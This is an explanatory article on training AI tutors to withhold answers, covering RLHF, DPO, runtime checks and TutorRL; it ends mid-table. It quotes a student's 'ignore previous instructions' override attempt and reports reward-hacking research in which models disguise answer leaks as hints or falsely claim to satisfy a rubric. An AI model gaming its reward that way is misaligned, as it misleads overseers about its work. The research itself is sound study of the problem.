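# Training a model to withhold answers, compared with enforcing the limit at runtime

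## What does it mean for a model to withhold an answer?

A language model withholds an answer when it replies to a user but leaves out what the user asked for. Researchers have studied this most closely in AI tutors. Suppose a student stuck on an algebra problem types "just tell me the answer". The model can solve the problem, but a good tutor declines and still offers something useful, such as a question about the next step or a reminder of a forgotten rule. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes such a tutor for two undergraduate courses in data structures and calls the situation refusal-under-knowledge.

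To make a model withhold an answer, developers can train it until it seldom produces that answer, or they can leave the model unchanged and add software that checks each reply and blocks those that reveal too much. The second approach is called runtime enforcement because the checks run while the system is in use. A much simpler alternative to both is to add a line to the model's instructions asking it not to give the answer.

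### Three reasons to withhold

Besides tutoring, a model may hold back because it lacks the confidence to answer (abstention), or because the request is harmful or outside what the system is for (refusal). General-purpose assistants rarely withhold answers except for safety. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) describe current systems as optimised for instant and complete responses, with safety the only reason to refuse. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), from the research institute Ai2, argues for a wider view and lists several kinds of request that a model should not simply go along with even though they pose no danger. One example is a question that rests on a false premise, such as when George Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*.

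The tutor's case doesn't fit the existing theory well. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, proposes three tests for an ideal system: whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is in its reply, and whether the question and reply accord with human values. If any of the three scores zero, the system withholds completely. (The survey calls all of this abstention; using the word only for withholding due to low confidence keeps the cases distinct.) An algebra exercise passes every test, because it has an answer, the model is confident and correct, and the answer harms nobody. A system that used only these tests would therefore give the solution.

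A tutoring model withholds an answer because the student has not yet worked it out. It may be fine to answer the same question from the same student a week later, or once the teacher has given permission. The reason to refuse a harmful request is usually visible in the request or the reply, while the decision to abstain depends on how reliable the model is on that question. A tutor needs information about the student that may not appear in the conversation, and a student in a hurry has an incentive to misstate it.

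### The trial in Turkey

Whether a tutor should withhold answers is an empirical question. The most cited evidence comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), a randomised trial at a large Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions during the autumn term of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, students worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

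The researchers randomly assigned classrooms to three arms, which differed only in the practice period. The control arm had textbooks and notes. A second arm also had GPT Base, a chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 with a short prompt containing the problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. The third arm had GPT Tutor, the same interface with a much longer prompt that included an instruction never to provide the full solution. Independent graders marked the work on a scale from 0 to 1.

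| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.137 higher (48%) | 0.054 lower (17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.361 higher (127%) | 0.004 lower (no detectable difference) |

Students with GPT Base beat the control group in practice, when they had the tool, but did worse on the exam, when they didn't. Students with GPT Tutor made a far larger gain in practice, scoring more than twice as high as the control group, but showed no measurable gain or loss on the exam. They believed they had done better than the control group on the exam, and the GPT Base students did not notice that they had done worse.

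An earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* attributes the loss to copying. Students with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer, which was frequently wrong. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right 51% of the time. If students had been studying these replies, logical errors in them should have led to mistakes on the matching exam problems, but Bastani and colleagues found no evidence of this. For arithmetic errors, which were rarer, the estimated effect is negative but only marginally significant. The wrong answers lowered practice scores but mostly didn't carry over to the exam, which is roughly what one would expect if students copied without reading.

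The study's design cannot show whether withholding answers protected the GPT Tutor students, because the GPT Tutor prompt did more than ban full solutions. It also contained the correct solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes, and advice from teachers on how to respond to them. For example, one eleventh-grade problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The notes gave four steps to the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and a warning for any student who took the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3. No classroom had only the ban or only the notes. The evidence on copying suggests that correct answers alone did not protect the exam scores, since wrong ones seem to have done little damage to them, but the teachers' hints are harder to rule out as a cause.

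The trial also provides no evidence for favouring training over enforcement, or the reverse. The two chat tools differed only in their prompts, so GPT Tutor's withholding came from written instructions alone. GPT-4 is also an old model. Current models seldom get school mathematics wrong, so a student who copied from one today would get a much higher practice score with just as little effort.

A more recent study, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, some of them with off-the-shelf AI that had no added rule against giving answers. The students with AI scored higher on an immediate test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. An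 assistant that supplies whatever a student requests can therefore help learning, provided the student still does the thinking. Withholding matters most where students would otherwise skip the thinking, as many of the Turkish students evidently did.

Learning researchers were studying this problem, which they call the assistance dilemma, well before chatbots existed. Too much help removes the effort that produces learning, too little leaves the student stuck, and the right amount changes from one moment to the next. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues had experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of real tutoring sessions and mark the moments that called for a decision. By majority vote, 738 of these moments called for support and 260 for more of a challenge, so a tutor that always withheld help would have been wrong at most of them. The judgment was not easy even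 for the teachers. When several of them assessed the same moment, they agreed unanimously on whether it called for support 68% of the time.

### From pretraining to the finished reply

Developers can intervene at each of several stages before a student sees a chat model's output. In pretraining, they train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The resulting model can continue an algebra problem with its solution because solutions often follow problems in text. Nothing at this stage distinguishes having an answer from giving it. Wen and colleagues found no research on teaching models to abstain during pretraining.

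In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect conversations with replies they approve of and train the model further to imitate those replies. Someone building a tutor can include conversations in which a student says "just tell me" and the tutor responds with a question about the next step.

Preference training then works from comparisons. People, or other models, look at two replies to the same message and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model to score replies, then adjust the language model to produce replies that score highly. Preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs; the best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In both cases, the model's behaviour depends heavily on whether the raters prefer complete solutions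 or well-chosen hints. Training of this kind makes a leaked answer less likely but not impossible.

After training, a product's developer can still steer the model with a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and that users normally do not see. The long prompt behind GPT Tutor was a system prompt.

In a runtime check, separate software inspects the model's draft reply before the student sees it. The software then passes the draft on, sends it back for another attempt, or replaces it with a fallback, which is a safe reply kept ready. In Pisan's tutor, software outside the model also works out beforehand how much help the turn allows, using records that the student cannot edit. Pisan calls this explicit limit a contract. Training, by contrast, changes what the model is likely to draft.

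OpenAI makes a similar distinction in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay about its public document on how its models should behave. The Model Spec covers the model but not the whole product, which has further layers, including monitoring and policy enforcement. OpenAI also acknowledges that training cannot cover every situation that arises in real use, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

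### Prompting as the yardstick

A developer can write or change a rule in a system prompt in a minute. Training needs data and computing power, and a runtime check needs engineering and adds delay, so either one is worth using only if it works noticeably better than a good prompt.

Prompting still depends on earlier training, though. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a developer who instructs the model to tutor a ninth-grade algebra student by giving hints and never the full solution. The student tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and solve a word problem step by step. OpenAI wants the model to offer to work through the problem with the student, and to ask how they might turn the description into an equation. This is because the *Model Spec* ranks OpenAI's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. The ranking has no effect until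 training has taught the model to follow it, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully do so.

OpenAI itself used prompting for study mode, a ChatGPT setting for people who want to learn something and not just get an answer. It built the mode on custom system instructions because it could revise them quickly in response to feedback, and accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" as a tradeoff. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked.

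Zhang and colleagues measured how much a more detailed prompt improves models' tutoring. They stopped real tutoring transcripts at 520 of the moments their teachers had marked and had each of seven models take over for three replies, with another model playing the student. The simple prompt asked for great tutoring, while the detailed one explained when to support a student and when to demand more. The researchers then scored how often each model avoided doing more of the thinking than the student needed, which includes giving away answers but is broader. With the simple prompt, the models avoided this at 17% (GPT 5.5) to 60% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) of moments. With the detailed prompt, the range was 60% (GPT 5.4 mini) to 91% (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

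That is a large improvement for a few paragraphs of text, but the best model still fails at about one moment in eleven. The exact figures deserve some caution because a language model did the scoring, and in a validation test it caught only 68% of the cases of excessive help that at least one teacher had flagged. The simulated students also tended to learn unnaturally well, which makes the test easier than tutoring a teenager who is determined to get the answer. Newer models may do better on both prompts.

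Prompts can also fail in less predictable ways. When Ai2 added a system prompt telling models which kinds of request to refuse, the models improved most on unsafe requests and on those that treated the model as a person. Results for other kinds were mixed, and sometimes the models complied more often than they had without the prompt. Pisan suggests that prompts for tutors fail because a single prompt has to make the model warm, Socratic, factually grounded and unwilling to reveal the answer, and these aims conflict once a student presses the model.

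### Leaks and over-blocking

A system that withholds answers can make two kinds of error. A leak is a reply that gives away what the system should have withheld. On the Turkish line problem, the most obvious leak would be the equation 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. A reply that supplies the slope, writes out y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2) and asks the student to simplify it is also a leak, because it leaves almost nothing to work out. The other error is over-blocking, where the system stops or weakens a reply that the rules allowed. A tutor over-blocks if a student asks what parallel lines have in common and it replies that it cannot discuss the exercise. Ai2 gives the example of a model that rejects a question about how to break into the car detailing business because it resembles a question about breaking into cars.

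Either error is easy to eliminate if nobody counts the other. Suppose a tutor receives 100 requests, of which 40 ask for the answer to a live exercise and 60 ask for help that the rules allow. Here are invented results for four tutors:

| Tutor | Leaks, out of 40 | Over-blocked replies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 40 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Declines everything | 0 (0%) | 60 (100%) |
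| Strict | 2 (5%) | 30 (50%) |
| Moderate | 6 (15%) | 3 (5%) |

The tutor that declines everything leaks the least, but it is useless. Compared with the moderate tutor, the strict tutor has four fewer leaks in total and wrongly blocks 27 more requests for help, so it is the better choice only if one leak does as much harm as about seven blocked requests. That is quite plausible during an exam but doubtful for homework, because students who meet too many refusals can go back to an ordinary chatbot that withholds nothing. Pisan makes this argument and sets separate pass marks for the two errors. In a suite of hostile test messages, no confirmed solution code may reach the student. On honest requests for help, the LLM judge (a second language model that grades replies against a written rule) may send back at most 5% of drafts, and a single outright block counts as a failure.

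The leakage rate also depends on the denominator. The strict tutor's two leaks are 5% of its replies to students who asked for the answer, but only 2% of all 100 replies, and adding easy requests to the test could lower the figure further. Counting whole conversations raises the rate. If each reply to a demand for the answer has a 5% chance of leaking and the student asks ten times, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For the moderate tutor, at 15% per reply, it is about 80%. These estimates assume that the ten attempts are independent. They are not, because students change tactics after a refusal and the model's later replies depend on what came before, so evaluators have to run whole conversations to measure the rate per conversation.

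## Why does preference training make a model inclined to answer?

Preference training moves a model towards the kinds of replies that raters prefer. It mostly teaches the model to answer, although in principle it could teach withholding just as easily. The model already tends to answer before preference training begins because, as Macina, Kapur and Sachan note in *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), pretraining text is full of questions followed by answers. Raters who compare single replies then often strengthen this tendency by preferring the reply that answers.

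### From comparisons to a reward model

Suppose a student asks for the answer to an algebra exercise and a rater compares two draft replies, one that tells the solution and one that gives a hint. To turn many thousands of such choices into a reward model's scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. In the version that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

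exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where r is the reward. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, since adding 10 to both leaves the probability unchanged. With a gap of 0 the choice is a coin toss. A gap of 1 means that raters pick the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 4 means 98%.

Fitting the reward model uses the formula in reverse, to find scores from the raters' choices. For each comparison, training computes the probability of the rater's actual choice under the current scores, then adjusts the reward model to raise that probability. If raters chose the hint over the solution 88% of the time, the fitted gap would settle near 2 in favour of the hint, and it would be just as large in favour of the solution if they chose the solution that often.

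### Reward minus a penalty

In RLHF, developers next adjust the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average, over the new model's replies, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on replies similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model could end up producing only a few high-scoring replies.

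This problem has an exact solution:

new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β makes the factors more extreme.

DPO aims for the same solution. Rearranging the formula gives the reward of a reply as β × log(new probability / old probability), plus a term containing Z. That term is the same for every reply to a given message, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. The difference then depends only on the language model's new and old probabilities, so DPO doesn't need a separate reward model. Each update makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, and the updates are largest for the pairs that the model currently ranks most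 wrongly.

### How far a reward shifts the odds

Z cancels when we divide the formula for one reply by the formula for another, so training multiplies the odds of the first reply over the second by exp(reward gap/β).

Suppose a starting model tells the answer 80% of the time and hints otherwise, so the odds of telling are 4 to 1. If β is 0.5 and the reward model scores the hint 2 points higher, the odds of telling shrink by a factor of exp(2/0.5) = exp(4), or about 55. They fall from 4 to 0.073, which is a 6.8% chance of telling. If the gap is 4 points instead, the original odds shrink by a factor of exp(8), or about 2,980, and the chance falls to 0.13%.

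Now suppose the student writes something persuasive, perhaps that the deadline has passed and the teacher has released the solutions. The formula applies to each message separately, and the starting model may be far more likely to give the answer after this one. If its odds of doing so rise to 4,000 to 1 while the reward gap stays at 4, the trained model gives the answer 57% of the time.

| Starting odds of telling | Reward gap in favour of hinting | Chance of telling after training |
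|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 4 to 1 | 2 | 6.8% |
| 4 to 1 | 4 | 0.13% |
| 4,000 to 1 | 4 | 57% |

A finite reward therefore changes the odds of an answer but never makes one impossible. To bring the chance back down to 0.13% after the persuasive message, the reward gap would have to grow to about 7.5. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap that large means raters choose the hint more than 99.9% of the time.

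The figures are invented. They assume that the model has only two possible replies, that both have some probability at the start, and that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. The last row also assumes that persuasion changes the starting odds but not the reward gap. Developers could widen the gap for persuasive messages by including many of them in the comparisons, but they would have to anticipate what students will try.

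### Judging one reply at a time

Unlike the raters in the example so far, real raters often prefer a worked solution to a hint, partly because of how developers collect comparisons. A rater normally sees the conversation so far and two candidates for the next reply. The rater can check a worked solution on the spot, and it does what the student asked. The value of a question such as "what do parallel lines have in common?" depends on whether the student then remembers that the lines share a slope, finishes the exercise and can do a similar one in the exam, none of which has happened when the rater chooses. Macina and colleagues conclude that single-reply training penalises withholding and gives no credit to a question whose value shows several turns later.

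The optimum then amplifies the raters' preference. If they choose the complete solution 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1 in favour of giving it. With β at 0.5, the odds that the model gives the complete solution rise from 4:1 to about 30:1, so a model that gave it 80% of the time before preference training now gives it 97% of the time.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found signs of this bias in UltraFeedback, a large training dataset of AI-made comparisons. Questions appeared in 18.35% of the rejected replies but only 13.77% of the preferred ones. They also trained a model with 7 billion parameters on this data using DPO, and at ten points during training they had it play the supporter in emotional-support conversations. The longer it had trained, the less its follow-up and clarifying questions matched the places where human supporters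 had asked them. Supervised fine-tuning had no such effect. These were small models by today's standards, and asking a question is not the same as withholding an answer, but a tutor that withholds answers relies heavily on questions.

One remedy is to judge a reply after seeing how the conversation continues. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) tried this for ambiguous requests in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They suspected that raters prefer a complete answer that guesses the user's meaning to a question that would settle it. In their method, a simulated user responds to the clarifying question, the model replies again, and the first reply is labelled by whether users ended up with the answer they wanted. If a question and a direct answer do equally well, the method prefers the direct answer, which discourages needless questions. Training on these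 labels instead of the usual ones improved answer accuracy (F1, which counts both wrong and missing answers) by 4–5% on three small models.

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) score a reply by simulating the next few turns and averaging how well the resulting conversations go, based on task success, the user's time and how engaging the exchange is. In a trial with 201 people writing documents, an assistant trained this way raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

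Rewarding a model for how the whole conversation turns out does not by itself teach it to withhold answers. CollabLLM's reward depends on whether the task gets done, and an assistant can score very well on that by doing all of the work. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in tutoring. A tutor rewarded only for whether a simulated student could solve the problem after the conversation leaked the solution in 89.5% of conversations. To teach withholding, the reward has to measure something that giving the answer does not achieve, or penalise giving the answer directly.

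Developers can also change who or what does the rating. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) paired replies by novice teachers, who tended to correct mistakes by giving the answer, with versions that expert teachers had rewritten using hints and questions. General-purpose reward models scored the expert's version higher only slightly more often than chance. A small reward model trained on tutoring data did so 84% of the time.

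That test may be easy, because many of the novice replies were generic remarks such as "try again". *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) compared more closely matched replies. On 414 pairs of tutor replies, a general reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed with human preferences 64% of the time, while the paper's own model, with half a billion, agreed 74% of the time. The four raters had degrees in computer science or language processing and were not chosen for being teachers. In their written priorities, withholding the final answer came fifth out of six, behind factual accuracy, spotting the mistake, step-by-step guidance and addressing the student's misunderstanding. They also preferred a full solution once hints had clearly failed, which is sensible teaching. But a reward model trained on such judgments learns to treat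 revealing the answer as one fault among several, which a reply's other strengths can offset.

### When the model exploits the reward

Even by the better of Petukhova and Kochmar's two figures, the reward model disagrees with people on about a quarter of pairs. Some of that is ordinary disagreement between raters, but some of it is error. Training favours replies with high scores, and a reply can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that training can favour overrated replies even when the reward model is accurate on average, because optimisation concentrates on the replies where the error is large and positive. Researchers call the result reward over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving and then falls.

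*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the process with three possible replies, the worst of which has a starting probability of only 2% but the highest reward. A tutoring version, again with invented numbers, might have a third reply that looks like a hint but leaks: it writes out the whole equation and asks the student to simplify it. Suppose that the reward model has learned to like questions and gives this reply 3, against 2 for a genuine hint and 0 for telling. The optimum formula then gives these results as β falls and optimisation becomes stronger:

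| | Tells | Genuine hint | Leak phrased as a hint | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.46 |
| β = 1 | 29% | 56% | 15% | 1.56 |
| β = 0.5 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.33 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.02% | 15% | 85% | 2.84 |

The average reward rises at every step. Genuine hints become much more common at first, but the leak that the reward model overrates later replaces them. A developer watching only the reward, or only how often the model states the answer outright, would think the last model was the best.

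Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, the gold score rose and then fell. It followed the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, holding the model at an earlier point on the curve without improving the curve. The researchers warned that this finding might depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*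 (2024) found that a curve of the same form fits DPO and similar methods, so DPO does not avoid the problem by leaving out the reward model.

More recent work finds the problem in a newer kind of training, where a language model grades each reply against a written list of criteria, or rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions and checked the grader's decisions against a panel of three stronger models. With a weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers examined the criteria on which the model had just begun to earn credit. On medical questions, the share of this new credit rejected by all three panel models grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, the share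 stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend, so better grading greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The exploits can be crude. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which the reward model came to overrate apologies, and the language model apologised persistently until training collapsed. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a model that increasingly claimed its replies satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the rubric required. The equivalent in a tutor would be saying "here is a small hint" and then giving the solution.

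Developers can collect fresh comparisons on the model's new replies and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this reduces over-optimisation, but the benefit begins to level off after three rounds. Not every error in the reward model needs fixing. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some have almost no effect on training and others speed it up, for instance when the reward model scores mediocre replies too low and steers the language model away from them. For a tutor, the dangerous errors are high scores for replies that leak the answer and that the model is able to produce.

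Even a perfectly accurate grader could reward answers that should be withheld if its rubric mostly rewards replies for what they contain. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking that its claims were true or that it left out what it should. During training with the strong grader on medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's replies were more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The researchers do not claim to have proved that the weighting caused this. "Do not give the answer" is a rule about what to leave out, and with weights like these a reply that contained everything the rubric rewarded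 would score at least 0.90 out of 1 even if it broke every such rule.

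## How is a tutor trained with a penalty for giving the answer away?

It is still unusual to build an AI tutor by training the model to teach. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), Adak, Hazra and colleagues reviewed 88 studies of tutors built on language models and found that the model had been trained for teaching in only 15. Some tutors are trained by supervised fine-tuning and others on preference pairs. TutorRL, the system that most directly addresses giving answers away, scores whole conversations and subtracts a penalty when the tutor reveals too much.

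### Imitating teachers

Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of good tutoring, and few are public, partly because recordings of real lessons raise privacy problems. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023) created such examples for *MathDial* by having 91 people with teaching experience tutor a language model that played a confused student, which produced 2,861 conversations about grade-school word problems. Before writing each reply, the teacher had to choose a move, such as directing the student to the next step, probing their reasoning or telling them part of the solution. Telling was the rarest move, but it became more common late in a conversation, when the student was stuck.

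Macina and colleagues then fine-tuned Flan-T5, a small model with 780 million parameters, on these conversations and tested it on a simulated student. In 4% of conversations, it stated the final answer within ten turns and before the student had found it, the same rate as the human teachers. The 2023 version of ChatGPT, working from a prompt, did so in 32%. But students reached the right answer only 39% of the time with the fine-tuned tutor, compared with 53% with ChatGPT and 82% with the teachers. With a program that only asked "What is the next step?", they reached it 25% of the time. The test also counted a tutor as giving the answer away only if it stated the final answer, so a tutor that worked through every step except the last would have passed.

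*SocraticLM* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used far more data, with 35,000 synthetic conversations covering six types of simulated student. In the paper's own evaluation, the model's teaching scored more than 12% higher than GPT-4's, but when Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested it later, it leaked the answer in 40.4% of conversations. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce the teachers' replies, but it doesn't mark a leak as worse than any other reply the teachers didn't write. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) adds that imitation can leave developers with little direct control over how much a hint reveals.

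### Learning from pairs of replies

A preference pair marks one reply as worse than another. Because collecting these pairs from teachers is expensive, Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, generated them automatically. GPT-4 and a smaller, fine-tuned tutor each replied to the same simulated biology student. Each model labelled its reply with an assessment of the student's work, its chosen action (such as giving a hint or the solution) and the stage the problem had reached. If any label differed, the researchers treated GPT-4's reply as the better one.

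After DPO on these pairs, Llama 3.1 8B produced the same labels as the GPT-4 tutor 77% of the time in new conversations, up from 64% after fine-tuning alone. The fine-tuned model's accuracy dropped from 75% to 60% over eight rounds of conversation, while the DPO version's stayed at about 75%.

A second test measured withholding more directly than agreement with GPT-4 did. It compared perplexity on hints with perplexity on solutions given too early. Perplexity is lower for text that a model is more likely to produce. For the untrained Llama, the two were nearly equal, at 2.02 for hints and 2.04 for solutions. Fine-tuning moved these to 1.77 and 2.44, and DPO then moved them to 1.70 and 2.45. Sonkar and colleagues take their results as strong evidence for preference training, but on this measure fine-tuning produced most of the change. Mistral, another of the three models, showed the same pattern.

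In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) used two scores to build preference pairs of tutor responses. A model of student behaviour predicted the probability that the student's next response would be correct, and GPT-4o marked the tutor's response on a six-item rubric that included withholding the final answer. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o, then applied DPO using the pairs. The predicted chance of a correct student response rose to 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

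DPO hardly changed how often the tutor withheld the final answer. The tutor withheld it in 99% of replies after DPO, as did the version trained only to imitate GPT-4o. The base model withheld it in 94% of replies when given a detailed prompt, and a version trained to imitate *MathDial*'s human tutors did so in 90%. If replies are independent, a tutor that withholds the answer 94% of the time would leak it in 27% of five-reply conversations, compared with 5% for a tutor that withholds it 99% of the time.

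The rubric also missed partial leaks. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half-dozen, and the student has to find her profit on 50 dozen. GPT-4o's reply worked out that a half-dozen costs $25 and earns $5, which left the student little to do except multiply. That reply scored 10 out of 10, as did the DPO tutor's reply, which asked the student to divide 50 by 2.

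These methods score the tutor's next reply. Adak and colleagues describe a more recent method, by Shi and colleagues (2026), that also simulates how the conversation might continue and counts the simulated outcome toward the reply's score. TutorRL scores only finished conversations.

### A score for the whole conversation

Preference pairs are usually fixed before training starts, so the model isn't trained on the conversations its own replies would lead to. TutorRL instead has the current version of the tutor hold complete conversations with a simulated student, scores those conversations, updates the tutor and repeats with the updated version.

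The tutor starts as the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Llama 3.1 8B plays the student. Every problem has a single numerical answer, and the student model solves about 25% of them alone. The tutor's prompt contains the problem and an instruction never to reveal the answer, but not the solution. The untrained tutor can solve only 66% of the problems, so it sometimes has no correct answer to withhold. The student opens about half of the conversations with an attempt at the problem, and the tutor opens the rest. Each conversation ends when the tutor closes it or after 16 turns.

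After the tutoring conversation, the student model writes eight complete solutions with the transcript still in its context. The solve rate is the share of these solutions that reach the right answer. If the transcript contains the answer, the student model only needs to copy it.

Another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then judges the conversation under two sets of instructions. One asks whether the tutor revealed the answer or key steps too early. The other concerns style, and rejects conversations in which, for example, the tutor's messages are too long or it does most of the talking. The judge gives two verdicts under each, and a conversation is accepted only if all four are favourable. The reward is

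reward = solve rate + (accepted − 1) × λ

where "accepted" is 1 or 0 and λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty. An accepted conversation earns its solve rate, and a rejected one earns its solve rate minus λ. Smaller terms reward the tutor for closing a conversation before the turn limit and penalise replies that run past the length limit.

TutorRL uses these rewards to update the tutor with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task, in this case eight conversations about each problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each conversation's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the tutor's replies from above-average conversations more likely and those from below-average conversations less likely.

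Suppose the penalty λ is 0.75 and the tutor gives the answer away in two of eight conversations, with a solve rate of 0.9, and gives only hints in the other six, with a solve rate of 0.5. If the judge classifies all eight correctly, the leaking conversations each receive a reward of 0.15 and the others 0.5. After the adjustment, each leaking conversation scores −1.73 and each hinting one +0.58, so training moves the tutor towards hints. Without the penalty, the scores would be +1.73 for leaking and −0.58 for hinting, and training would move the tutor towards giving the answer away.

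Training compares conversations only within a group, so the penalty has no effect when the judge rejects all eight, because subtracting λ from every reward leaves the differences between them unchanged. The tutor then learns to prefer whichever rejected conversation helped the student most, which may be the one that leaked the most. Every reply in a conversation also gets the same score, so if the tutor leaks the answer at the end, training makes its good early questions less likely too.

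### How large the penalty has to be

With a perfect judge and the solve rates above, telling earns 0.9 − λ and hinting earns 0.5, so hinting pays better only if λ is more than 0.4. If the judge misses half of the leaks, telling earns 0.9 − λ/2 on average, and λ has to be more than 0.8. In general, as long as the judge never rejects a good conversation,

λ > (solve rate after telling − solve rate after hinting) / share of leaks caught

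If the judge sometimes rejects good hints, λ has to be larger still. For example, if it catches half of the leaks but also rejects 10% of the hinting conversations, the reward for hinting falls to 0.5 − 0.1λ and λ has to be more than 1. If it rejected hints as often as leaks, no penalty would be large enough. Requiring four favourable verdicts catches more leaks but also rejects more good hints. If four independent verdicts each wrongly rejected 5% of good conversations, together they would reject about 19%.

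The threshold also differs from problem to problem. On a very hard one, the solve rate might be 5% after hints and 95% after the tutor tells the answer, which puts the threshold at 0.9 even with a perfect judge. A λ of 0.75 would discourage leaks on the easier problem, but the tutor would still gain by leaking on this one. The two solve rates can't differ by more than 1, so a λ above 1 removes the incentive to leak on every problem, but only if the judge makes no mistakes.

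Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that gives every rejected conversation a reward of −λ, regardless of its solve rate. A tutor that leaks the answer then gets credit for the student's success only when the judge misses the leak. If the judge misses half of the leaks, telling earns at most 0.45 in the example, which is less than hinting earns, even when λ is zero.

In the example with eight conversations, every λ above the 0.4 threshold gives the same scores, −1.73 and +0.58, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. Real solve rates vary more, so a larger λ gives the judge's verdict more weight relative to how much the student was helped. *PEARL* (2026), which describes a later tutor trained by reinforcement learning, warns that when developers simply average several objectives, the most variable ones can dominate the updates and destabilise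 training.

### Results

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on 500 new problems. The gain in the table is the student model's solve rate after the conversation minus its solve rate before, in percentage points.

| Tutor | Conversations with a leak | Gain in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3% | 11.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.0% | 8.9 |
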